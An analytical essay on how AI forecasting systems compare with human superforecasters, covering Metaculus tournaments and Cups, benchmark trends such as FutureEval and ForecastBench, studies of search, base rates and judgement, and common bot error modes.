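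Metaculus ran no Pro comparison in the second half of 2025. In the next one, in spring 2026, most of the gap had gone. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes a narrow win for the Pros that chance could easily explain. The bots averaged −1.25 against the Pros, which is what a team would score against a perfect forecaster if it answered between 62% and 63% on events with a true chance of 70%. The interval around that average still allows a Pro lead of 4.9 points, equivalent to answering 55% on the same events, which would matter to someone making decisions based on the forecasts.

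The spring interval is less than half as wide as the one from the second quarter of 2025, although the number of questions was almost the same. It is narrower because scores varied much less from question to question, which probably means the bots and the Pros were giving more similar forecasts.

The Pros and the bots did not give the same forecasts, however. The Pros had the better score on 64% of the shared questions, and if each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. The bots nearly matched them overall because many of the bots' wins were larger. Winning more questions doesn't show that the Pros were better forecasters. Someone who always answers 90% on events with a true chance of 70% will beat a rival who correctly answers 70% seven times out of ten and still have the worse average score. Perhaps the Pros gave higher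 probabilities to the likelier outcome and lost more points when they were wrong.

In spring the bots did best on numerical questions, where their score rose to +3.5 from −23.2 in the second quarter of 2025. Their multiple-choice score rose slightly more, from −32.9 to −5.0, but there were only nine of those questions. There were only 27 numerical questions, and the way forecasters enter their answers may have helped the bots. Some bot makers had worked out that they could put all their probability on whole numbers when no other answers were possible, which is laborious for a person drawing a curve on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them. Its software also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst mistakes, but its website stops people from submitting such forecasts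 too.

Results for the summer season came out in December 2026. Wilson found no clear change in the bot team's position since spring (p = 0.784). Among individuals, four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Some of that drop may be due to the growth of the field from 173 bots to 274, since a larger field makes it more likely that a bot places high by luck.

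This series is good evidence that AI forecasting lagged behind other AI capabilities, at least until mid-2025. By then language models had passed people on many exams and programming tests, but the Pros were still far ahead at forecasting. The series can't yet settle whether AI forecasting will plateau. We would expect two seasons with a gap near zero whether AI had stopped at the level of top human forecasters or was on its way past them.

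The results near zero are for a team of good bots, not AI systems in general. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

Good Judgment correctly points out that all of Metaculus's questions in these contests are short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. The same limit applies to the Metaculus Cup. Good Judgment also says that in its own work for clients, admittedly a small sample, it hasn't found language models to equal superforecasters.

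### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is held each season and draws hundreds of entrants, mostly amateurs. In summer 2025, a simple bot that Metaculus built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551. In the fall Cup, which ended in January 2026, an AI system from the British company Mantic came fourth. According to the news report *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026), this was the best result by an AI system in a major general forecasting tournament and put Mantic ahead of 99% of the human competitors.

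That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because most Cup entrants answer only some of the questions. In the fall Cup, only 42 entrants forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. Metaculus's own bot came 23rd both among all 539 entrants and among those 42, so the 22 entrants who beat it were all in the smaller group. Fourth place among 42 committed forecasters is still a strong result.

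In spring 2026, people took the top two places, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer Cup, Astral Codex Ten reported these results and judged that people and AI were statistically tied. By then, Preseen's system had dropped to 40th, while two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were doing well again. If the order among the fifty or so committed forecasters were pure luck, about two of the ten would be likely to repeat, so four suggests some skill and a lot of luck.

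At that point, Metaculus forecasters saw a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that one would win a Cup before 2030. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was in first place with 661 points, according to the leaderboard reproduced in Telling the Future. Two people followed with 621 and 588 points, then the bots from Cassi AI and Mantic with 557 and 533.

The Cup ended on 5 September with AI systems in first, second and fifth place and people in third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The newspaper reports that one company, FutureSearch, came fifth and that another, Preseen, finished outside the top five. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits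 Times, also reports that two AI models took the top spots.

The 15% forecast was not necessarily bad, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. Someone who had given a bot win 50% should gain credibility relative to the Metaculus forecasters, but only by a factor of about 3.3 (0.50 ÷ 0.15).

### Why one Cup settles little

In the earlier example of an event with a true chance of 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected Brier score only 0.01 better than one who says 0.6. On a single question, the better forecaster's score is lower by 0.07 if the event happens and higher by 0.13 if it doesn't. These two results are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation of the difference is

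0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092.

This is about nine times the expected advantage. A common standard for designing experiments is 80% power, meaning that a real difference of the expected size would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five. At the usual 5% threshold, this requires

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.092 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 660 independent questions.

(The exact standard deviation is slightly below 0.092.) With the 340 questions in the earlier calculation, the forecasters' expected lead would be twice its standard error, but their actual lead would fall short of that about half the time. Using Metaculus's logarithmic score instead of the Brier score would make little difference to the number of questions needed, which would be about 690.

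A Metaculus Cup has about 50 questions, so the standard error of the average difference is 0.092 ÷ √50, or 0.013, which is larger than the better forecaster's expected advantage of 0.01. In a contest between two people, the worse forecaster would finish ahead more than one time in five. With dozens of serious entrants, the winner will usually be both good and lucky.

The number of AI systems among the contenders also matters. On 20 August they held five of the top ten places. If ten equally good forecasters finished in random order and five of them were bots, a bot would win half the time, and bots would take the top two places 22% of the time. So the September result would be unsurprising if the best AI systems and the best human entrants were equally good, or if the AI systems were somewhat better.

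A single question can change who leads. The August leader was 40 points ahead of the runner-up. If an event happened, a forecaster who had put it at 90% the whole time the question was open would gain about 40 points on one who had put it at 60%.

Scores in a Cup depend partly on how many questions an entrant answers, not only on judgement. Metaculus adds up each entrant's scores, so a good forecaster loses points by skipping questions. If laertes earned its 661 points over fifty questions, it averaged about 13 per question, and skipping ten would have dropped it from first to fifth or lower. This favours bots, which can answer every question without getting tired or taking time off.

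Bots also benefit from frequent updating, because Metaculus averages the peer score over the time a question is open. Suppose a question is open for 30 days, and on the tenth day some news raises the true chance from 30% to 80%. A bot moves to 80% at once, while a person who would reach the same conclusion doesn't look at the question again for a week. The bot's expected gain over the person is about 12 points on that question, almost six times the expected loss from forecasting 60% instead of 70% in the earlier example. This speed is useful to anyone who needs current forecasts, but it isn't the ability people usually have in mind when they ask whether AI can forecast as well as a superforecaster. The Pro comparisons avoid the issue by scoring only the forecasts that stand when a question closes.

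The human entrants may also not be the best available, as the Hindustan Times notes. Cash prizes for people in the summer Cup totalled only $5,000, which is not much for months of work. Astral Codex Ten later cited the Cup as an example of AI equalling or beating top human performance. "Equalling" fairly describes the Cup and the Pro comparisons together, but the Cup alone is too short to support "beating".

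Other Metaculus contests might show where AI is strongest. In Market Pulse, a finance tournament, Preseen's bot beat every human entrant, including one who did well in both Cups. Astral Codex Ten's overall guess is that the best bots are very slightly better than people in finance and very slightly worse at everything else. This would be because finance has plenty of data and well-defined questions. That fits the residue version of the claim, in which AI does best on such questions, but the evidence for a difference between finance and other subjects is limited.

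### Human forecasters use AI too

ForecastBench compares AI systems with a human score from 2024, whereas the human competitors in Metaculus's contests change along with the AI systems. Both the Pros and the people in the Cup can use language models for research. A tie between Pros and bots therefore means that AI systems working without human help did as well as people who can use AI.

In an early experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, forecast only about as well as the median member of the public in 2024, so an AI system apparently doesn't need to forecast better than its users to help them. But the result may not apply to Pros, who have less to learn from an assistant at that level.

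When Metaculus asked some of its Pros in 2025 what had made them better forecasters, they said learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped more than AI tools. The tools have improved a lot since then. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI as another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions.

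If the Pros have become more accurate by using AI, the head-to-head scores understate how much the bots have improved since 2024. The Pros' use of AI could also help explain why the two teams' scores now differ so little from question to question, since some Pros may be consulting the same models that the bots use. A Pro who mostly adopted a model's forecast would be about as accurate as the bots, but that accuracy would be a poor measure of human judgement. Metaculus could test this by asking some Pros to work without language models, though at least some professionals no longer forecast that way.

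## Whether forecasting skill rises with general capability

By summer 2026, teams of good bots and teams of Pros were about equally accurate. Whether AI got there late depends on when it reached the same standard at other things. For any other skill, such as contest programming, the lag is

lag = date AI matched top people at forecasting − date AI matched top people at the other skill.

Each skill has its own lag, which is positive if forecasting came later. The late-arrival version of the claim predicts that most of these lags are positive and fairly long. The dates for forecasting and the other skill should use the same human standard, because beating an average exam candidate is easier than beating a superforecaster. They should also concern the same kind of AI system. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, which would put forecasting 29 years behind chess, but Deep Blue could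 only play chess.

This lag is separate from the delay between specialised forecasting systems and general models, though the two are easy to confuse. A specialised system is usually a language model inside a scaffold that a start-up has spent months refining. A general model is something like ChatGPT or Claude in the form available to anyone. If a specialised system matches superforecasters in July and a general model does so the following January, users wait six months for good, cheap forecasts, but that delay doesn't show whether forecasting is harder for AI than programming.

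### Why general progress might or might not carry over

A forecaster has to read the question and the news, do arithmetic with base rates, reason about causes, and judge how far to trust the conclusion. Bastani and colleagues list similar skills and see them as a reason to test AI reasoning with forecasting.

Forecasting has several parts, and weakness in one could limit overall skill. Suppose a forecast is good only if the reading, arithmetic, causal reasoning and self-assessment behind it are all right, and an AI system gets reading and arithmetic right 99% of the time each, causal reasoning 90% and self-assessment 60%. If these are independent, 53% of its forecasts are good. Perfect reading and arithmetic would raise that to only 54%, while raising self-assessment to 90% would bring it to 79%. Such a system could keep improving at exams and programming while its forecasts hardly changed.

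*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving models recent news made their forecasts more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others. The typical mistakes were believing rumours, giving too much weight to the latest events, and drifting from the question's definition of a term.

However, if general training improves every part of forecasting skill, including the weakest, forecasting will improve without anyone working on it. A scaffold can also make up for some weaknesses, for example by searching for missing facts or averaging several runs to reduce random error. So the disagreement is about whether ordinary AI progress improves the weakest part. Metaculus has much of the relevant data.

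### Models and scaffolds on Metaculus

In Metaculus's first four seasons, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the biggest difference between bots was which language model they used. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which share a prompt of about 30 lines and differ mainly in the model. Each bot reads a news summary, answers the prompt five times, and submits a combined forecast. According to Metaculus, the best of these bots came 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the four seasons. The third-season winner used OpenAI's o1, a general reasoning model. Wilson and Bash, who analysed that season, found it unsurprising that models near the top of ordinary leaderboards were also better forecasters.

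FutureEval, Metaculus's continuing benchmark, uses the same simple set-up to track progress over time. Metaculus counts only the forecasts from a model's first year, because older models' knowledge goes out of date. It converts head-to-head results into a skill score, with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, set at 0. Frontier models (the best available at the time) have gained about 0.9 points a month. A forecaster who says 60% when the true chance is 70% loses about 2.2 points on average, so the gain is like correcting an error of that size every two and a half months.

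On Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the public leaderboard, the best model in mid-2026 was Claude Opus 4.5, with 19.5 points. The community prediction had 22.4 and the Pros had 36.0. At 0.9 points a month, closing the gap to the Pros takes

(36.0 − 19.5) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 18 months.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so if the trend is a straight line, a model released in about May or June 2027 would match the Pros. Metaculus's own extrapolation gives around June 2027. When it launched the benchmark in February, Metaculus (2026) also projected that AI could pass the community by April 2026. The leaderboard didn't show this by mid-year, though the newest models may not have had enough resolved questions to appear.

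These projections are for simple bots, and bots with good scaffolds are well ahead of those. In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple bot on the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. At 0.9 points per month, that lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of model progress, which Metaculus summarises as nine months. A nine-month lead moves the projection for the best scaffolded bots from June 2027 to September 2026. In July, Astral Codex Ten made a similar calculation from the trend on Metaculus's graph and got early 2027. Several people in the field told its author that nine months was probably an underestimate.

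Scaffolds seem to have become more valuable. Of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, 34 used a frontier model, and Metaculus concluded that scaffolding choices matter much more once everyone uses a frontier model. In spring 2026, the best simple bot ranked 18th of 173, and for the first time none of Metaculus's own bots made the top ten.

But newer models explain some of that fall. The best simple bot ran on GPT-5.1 all season, while other bot makers could switch models partway through. Nine of the ten highest-placed makers who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4. Of the 33 features Metaculus tested, using GPT-5.4 correlated most strongly with a bot's score (r = 0.42), although no correlation was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

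Using any recent flagship model had a correlation of only 0.20 with the score. This might look like evidence that the model had stopped mattering, but a weak correlation is what one would expect when most bots already run on good models. (Height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players, for the same reason.)

In a cleaner test, Metaculus ran each of eight models twice, once with standard settings and once with more reasoning before each answer. All eight scored higher with more reasoning. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 4.6 points to 11.3. If the extra reasoning made no difference, all eight would improve by chance 1 time in 256. That figure assumes the pairs are independent, and they are not fully so because they all answered the same questions. Still, the result suggests that reasoning, which AI companies developed largely for maths and programming, also improves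 forecasts.

The improvement is uneven, though. On the longer-running leaderboard, GPT-5 scored no better with extra reasoning, and almost the same as o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Even a real two-year trend of 0.9 points a month can be a poor guide to whether the next model will forecast better than the last.

On ForecastBench, a newer model made up for a simpler scaffold. In January 2026, xAI's simple set-up tied with Cassi AI's elaborate one. Bastani and colleagues report that xAI used a preview of a newer model, while Cassi AI's system ran on o3 and GPT-5. Because the models came from different companies, we can't say exactly how many months of progress the scaffold was worth.

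Astral Codex Ten has since made an informed estimate that general models are about six months behind specialised systems and will match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. This is earlier than FutureEval's date of June 2027, partly because it describes ChatGPT and Claude, which can search repeatedly while they work on a question, whereas FutureEval's bots get one prompt and a summary of the news.

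### Correlations with general benchmarks

*ForecastBench* found in 2024 that models with greater general capability also tended to forecast better. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots and choose the better one, had lower (better) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.68. Models trained with more computation also had lower Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.67. Straight lines through these results reached the superforecasters' score at an Arena rating of 1406, or at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ training operations. The computation estimate was extremely rough, since the top of its 95% interval was almost 900 times the bottom.

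Newer work measures general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes a benchmark where models forecast events in simulated worlds. It reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between ECI and accuracy on ForecastBench across 23 models. On the simulated-world questions, the correlation was 0.63 at the forecast horizon where the relationship was clearest.

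Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between pairs of benchmarks from different fields, so forecasting seems to follow general capability about as closely as maths scores follow coding scores. But all these figures partly reflect the passage of time. A model from 2023 will be worse than one from 2026 at nearly everything, so including models from many years pushes correlations up, as Epoch AI warns.

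Even a perfect correlation between forecasting skill and general capability would be compatible with a long lag. Suppose that AI matches top programmers when the index reaches 140 and top forecasters when it reaches 160, and that the best model gains 10 points a year. AI would then match top forecasters two years after it matched top programmers, even though better models were always better forecasters. The correlations are evidence against the idea that forecasting needs its own breakthrough, but they don't show when AI will match top forecasters.

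There is also evidence that some kinds of forecasting improve slowly with general progress, or get worse. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tested language models on predicting the results of longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Performance was related to general benchmark scores (r² = 0.60), but the best model in that comparison, Yi 1.5 34B, was right only 65% of the time. Extrapolating the trend gave a maximum of 77%, so the researchers doubt that more pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) will be enough. However, Yi 1.5 34B was far weaker than the frontier models of 2026, and the extrapolation leaves out the extra reasoning that helped in Metaculus's paired test.

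*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) is more of a challenge to the idea that general progress is enough, because it reports inverse scaling, meaning that models with a higher ECI did worse on some forecasts. The pattern also appeared among ten OpenAI models (p = 0.008), so differences between companies can't be the whole explanation. The positive correlations on ForecastBench can still hold, because a model can improve on most questions and get worse on a few. But a rising average score would be misleading if those few questions had the most at stake.

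### Ranking new business ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared forecasts by language models with forecasts by people who evaluate businesses. The forecasts covered 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected every forecast between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone knew how much each project would raise, and deposited them in a public archive.

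Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model saw every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. For each comparison, it wrote an analysis and chose the project it expected to raise more. The researchers ranked the projects by number of wins and compared this ranking with the real one using rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

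| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Best of three investors | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Worst of three investors | 0.04 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor. (The paper's introduction gives roughly 60% for the best person, but its results give 67%, which fits the correlation better.) The model's advantage over the managers was clear (p = 0.001). Its advantage over the best investor was less certain (p = 0.063), because 30 projects is a small sample.

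The managers did much better on a different measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, about as good as the better language models' result. The best investor's five raised only 50% as much. So the managers were poor at ordering the mediocre projects but good at spotting the big successes, which an investor would mostly care about.

Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, with language models only. The correlations were slightly lower, and the models ranked in a moderately similar order (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.54). This makes it less likely that the strong results in the first test were luck, but it adds no evidence about how the models compare with people.

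The researchers checked whether other benchmarks, including tests of broad knowledge and programming, predicted success at this task. Only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, had a significant relationship with it. They interpret this to mean that foresight depends more on reasoning than on knowing facts. But they had only 19 models, and the study of longitudinal forecasts found nearly the opposite, with general knowledge among the better predictors and multi-step reasoning almost irrelevant. Claude models, which scored well on common benchmarks, finished near the bottom of the language models. So it isn't clear which general skills matter most for forecasting.

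None of the human participants was a superforecaster, and the three investors were MBA students or recent graduates, so the result doesn't show that AI had passed top human forecasters by November 2025. The task also left out much of what forecasters do, since nobody had to search for information or give a probability. Language models may have done so well because the task mostly required reading and judgement about what customers want. That would fit the argument about weak parts, since a model could be better than people at those skills and still lose to Pros on complete forecasts.

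In a related test, *PHBench* (2026) asked three Gemini models to predict which start-ups would raise a first large funding round. The models were given no text, only anonymous figures from each start-up's launch on the website Product Hunt. The flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not clearly better than two smaller and cheaper models. All three had very little room to reason, so the test is weak evidence of what the flagship could do with more time. Still, a model's general knowledge is probably less useful when the question contains nothing for it to recognise.

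### Which skills AI mastered first

The table below takes July 2026, when AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, as the date for forecasting.

| Skill | AI matched or passed top people | Forecasting's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | September 2025 | 10 months |
| Persuasion | June 2026 | 1 month |
| Research-level maths problems | September 2026 | −2 months |
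| Open-ended AI research | Not by July 2026 | Negative |

In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, one more than the best human team. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. But *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

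The maths entry is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. In September 2026, the Chinese technology news site QbitAI reported that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models. Probably no single mathematician could solve all the problems, so there is no direct human score to compare.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but the failure is consistent with AI being better at well-defined tasks than at deciding what is worth trying.

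Differences of a month or two in the table mean very little, because the dates are those of contests and announcements, and AI may have been able to perform as well earlier. The forecasting date is especially uncertain because Metaculus's bot team was far behind the Pros in mid-2025 and nearly level in the season that began in January 2026, with no comparison in between. If the table used that season instead of July, the lag behind contest programming would shrink to between four and seven months.

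The lag is longer if AI has to clearly beat top people rather than match them. OpenAI's system beat the best programming team, but AI has only tied with the best groups of forecasters. By the end of 2026, AI had not met this stricter standard in forecasting, so the lag behind programming was already 15 months and growing.

If ordinary people are the standard, AI forecasting lagged behind some other AI skills by at least a few months and perhaps well over a year. By mid-2024, language models had matched or beaten human accuracy on standardised tests and basic programming, and they had passed some of those exams before 2024. According to Bastani and colleagues, the public's median forecast was still ahead of every language model on ForecastBench in autumn 2024 but had fallen to 22nd place a year later, so AI overtook ordinary forecasters some time in between.

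On either standard, forecasting came later than exams and programming. The claim that it will be one of the last mental skills AI masters is much harder to defend, because open-ended research still seems further away. The comparison also depends on which skills are included. Researchers mostly build benchmarks for tasks with answers that a program can check quickly, and AI companies can train models on the same kinds of task, so forecasting will look late next to the many benchmarked skills that AI learned early. It would look less late next to running a company or choosing a research topic, but nobody has a good test of whether AI can do those as well as the best people.

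## Research, base rates and judgement about new events

People who forecast one-off events usually start with a base rate from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, and adjust it as they find current evidence. An AI system can go wrong at any step, but the main argument for a lasting human advantage concerns the adjustment, which requires judging how much a new development matters.

### A worked example

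Suppose the question is whether a coalition government will fall within a year. A forecaster finds 40 similar coalitions, six of which fell within a year, so the base rate is 15%. Then a junior partner threatens to leave. Partners also make such threats in coalitions that survive, but the forecaster thinks a threat is three times as likely if the government is about to fall. Bayes' rule turns that into an adjustment. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

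new odds = old odds × 3 = (0.15 ÷ 0.85) × 3 ≈ 0.53.

Odds of 0.53 correspond to a probability of 0.53 ÷ 1.53, or about 35%. The factor of three is probably a guess. A factor of two would give 26%, and a factor of five would give 47%.

Another forecaster might object that most of the 40 governments had comfortable majorities, while this one has a majority of one seat. Only eight of the 40 had a majority that small, and three of those fell, which gives a base rate of 37.5%. The same threat raises that to 64%. So two careful people who agree about all the facts could forecast 35% and 64%.

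The forecaster has no formula for choosing between the two classes. The eight governments resemble the current one more closely, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for their true rate of collapse runs from 14% to 69%, compared with 7% to 29% for the full 40. The forecaster could take a weighted average of the two rates, but would then have to choose the weights. A statistician with hundreds of similar classes can estimate good weights from the data, but someone forecasting whether one government will collapse mostly has to use judgement.

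It is also easy to count evidence twice. Suppose the eight governments were instead the ones in which a partner had threatened to leave. The 37.5% would then already include the effect of the threat, and multiplying the odds by three again would be a mistake. (Three of the six governments that fell would have had a threat, and five of the 34 that survived. That makes a threat 3.4 times as likely before a collapse, which takes 15% to exactly 37.5%.)

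### Whether explicit base rates help AI systems

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project who looked for comparison classes tended to be more accurate, and Metaculus found a similar pattern when it surveyed bot makers in autumn 2025. Among the prize winners, those whose bots explicitly calculated base rates tended to score higher (r = 0.38, p = 0.032). Of the makers of the top 15 bots, 40% reported that their bots did this, compared with 7% in the bottom half of the winners. But a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores, and people who calculate base rates carefully may build better bots in other ways too. The survey also asked about many features, so a few would correlate with the score by chance.

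*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tests this more directly. Murphy's agent keeps a written summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and revises it after every search. Supplying base rates for ForecastBench's time-series questions made almost no difference to the agent, because it found better data by searching. The same base rates did help a simple forecaster that used no language model. So base rates are useful, but a good agent may not need anyone to supply them, at least for questions about inflation or share prices, where choosing a reference class is easier than it is for the coalition government.

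Murphy also had the model estimate how likely each piece of evidence was under each outcome, then applied Bayes' rule as in the worked example. This was less accurate than letting the model revise its probability without a prescribed method. One possible reason is that news stories are rarely independent. If five newspapers report the same threat and a program triples the odds for each report, a probability of 15% becomes 98%.

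The blog post *Automated Oracle* describes a similar pattern in research on prompts. Asking a model "Out of 100 similar cases, how many times would this occur?" helped a little, but telling it to break the problem down, weigh the evidence and apply Bayes' rule did not.

### Finding current evidence

A language model has no information about events after its training data ends, unless it can search. In August 2025, the investment firm Bridgewater tested its forecasting system on live prediction markets with and without search, and hid the market prices from it in both cases. *AIA Forecaster* reports that, on the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The market scored 0.111.

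That ratio overstates how much information the searches added. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so about two-fifths of the gap arose because the system without search made confident forecasts that were wrong. These markets also closed within days of the forecasts, and recent news matters most over such short periods. On ForecastBench questions, search improved the same system's score by only 7%, from 0.123 to 0.114.

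How a system searches also matters. Bridgewater compared a version that wrote three queries at the start with one that could read the results and search again. The second version did better with both search services Bridgewater tried, and with the weaker service, the first was barely better than no search. This may be why several earlier studies, including the first ForecastBench paper, found no benefit from giving models access to news.

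Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) report in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that newer models also benefit from search. They gave eight models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and screened out any web page with later information. Search raised the Brier Index of all eight, by 3.4 points on average. Models that read more pages tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.83), but a model's accuracy without search was a poor predictor of its gain.

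Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points from searching. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two open-weight models, read the most and caught up with the most accurate models. Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation between reading and improvement precisely, but some of the difference between AI forecasters seems to come from how much research they do, which a developer can change.

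Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tried to separate research from judgement in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. They used 1,417 questions about events in the last quarter of 2025 and an archive of web pages saved before the outcomes. Four models first did their own research. Then all four made forecasts from the same summaries, without searching.

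| Model | Brier score with its own research | Brier score with shared summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus won the first contest because it was better at research. When every model had the same material, Gemini was the most accurate, so a leaderboard of complete systems may not show which model has the best judgement.

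Tyler Cowen guessed that a few pages of instructions from superforecasters would be enough to bring AI to their level. In the same experiment, a prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini's score on the shared summaries from 0.141 to 0.129, but made no difference to Opus, which scored 0.131 with or without the advice when it did its own research. Good instructions can therefore help some models, but perhaps not those that already forecast best.

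Research also makes forecasts less stable. Murphy ran his agent five times on one question, starting at 50% each time. The agent made different searches and found different evidence in each run, and its final forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On market questions, keeping the written summary cut the average spread between runs from 9 points to 3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and made its forecasts more accurate, though it didn't help GPT-5.4.

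### Where news helps and where it hurts

More evidence doesn't always improve a forecast. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* describes a test of four models on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, 25 in each of six subjects. The models answered first from memory and then with up to ten news extracts published before each question opened. The table shows how often their yes-or-no predictions were correct.

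| Subject | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |

(The figures for four models are simple averages of the published results.)

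Giving the models news improved their accuracy in finance and sports and reduced it most in entertainment and technology. All the losses came from the three older models and none from GPT-5, the newest, so the problem may have shrunk as models improved. However, one question changes a single model's accuracy by four percentage points, so most of GPT-5's changes are too small to interpret.

The high scores in geopolitics, where AI is supposed to be weak, may only mean that most of the events in question didn't happen, which favours a model that usually answers no. Accuracy also ignores how confident the model was. The study does give Brier scores, which take confidence into account, but some can't be right. GPT-4.1 was correct on 88% of the geopolitics questions and still scored 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the worst possible score would have been 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12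 × 1 = 0.34. It probably sometimes reported its confidence in a "no" when it should have given the probability of a "yes".

Without news, a model gave a 15% probability that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that such a rise was "likely", it gave 65%, but tariffs did not exceed 150%. Such a large change makes sense only if those headlines were about ten times as likely to appear if the rise was coming as if it wasn't. Newspapers report many proposals that governments never carry out, so a factor of two or three would have been more reasonable.

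Wang and colleagues describe related errors in models from 2026. Agents preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, and applied correct evidence to the wrong case. Following a consensus that turns out to be wrong isn't necessarily a mistake, since even a well-founded consensus is sometimes wrong. They also found that on about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than someone who always says 50%. That doesn't necessarily show poor forecasting either, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who answered 75% to everything would also do worse than that on a quarter of the questions.

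### Failures that better software can fix

AI forecasts sometimes fail because of basic errors that have little to do with foresight. Bot makers on Metaculus report that their bots sometimes mistook an open question for one that had already resolved, and submitted a forecast near 0 or 100%. Other bots relied on old news or misread the conditions for a question to resolve as yes. One leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a unit error.

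Liptay and colleagues published the full record of a case in which an agent nearly made such a mistake. The question was whether a union of Nigerian university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days, beginning between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 found that the union had been on strike since 13 October and concluded that the condition for a yes "has been met". Two steps later it corrected itself, because the strike had begun two days too early to count. If it had stopped searching sooner, it would presumably have forecast close to 100% on a question whose answer turned out to be no.

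AI systems make similar mistakes when they don't have to predict anything. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) examines systems that decide how a prediction market should resolve once the outcome is known. Their errors included missing evidence, confusion about which period the evidence referred to, and invented readings of the resolution criteria. Developers can reduce these errors by checking dates, having a second model reread the question, and blocking extreme forecasts on questions that are still open.

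*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* includes a question about whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. With news, it read about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and changed its answer to no. A fuller description of the question would probably have prevented this reading error.

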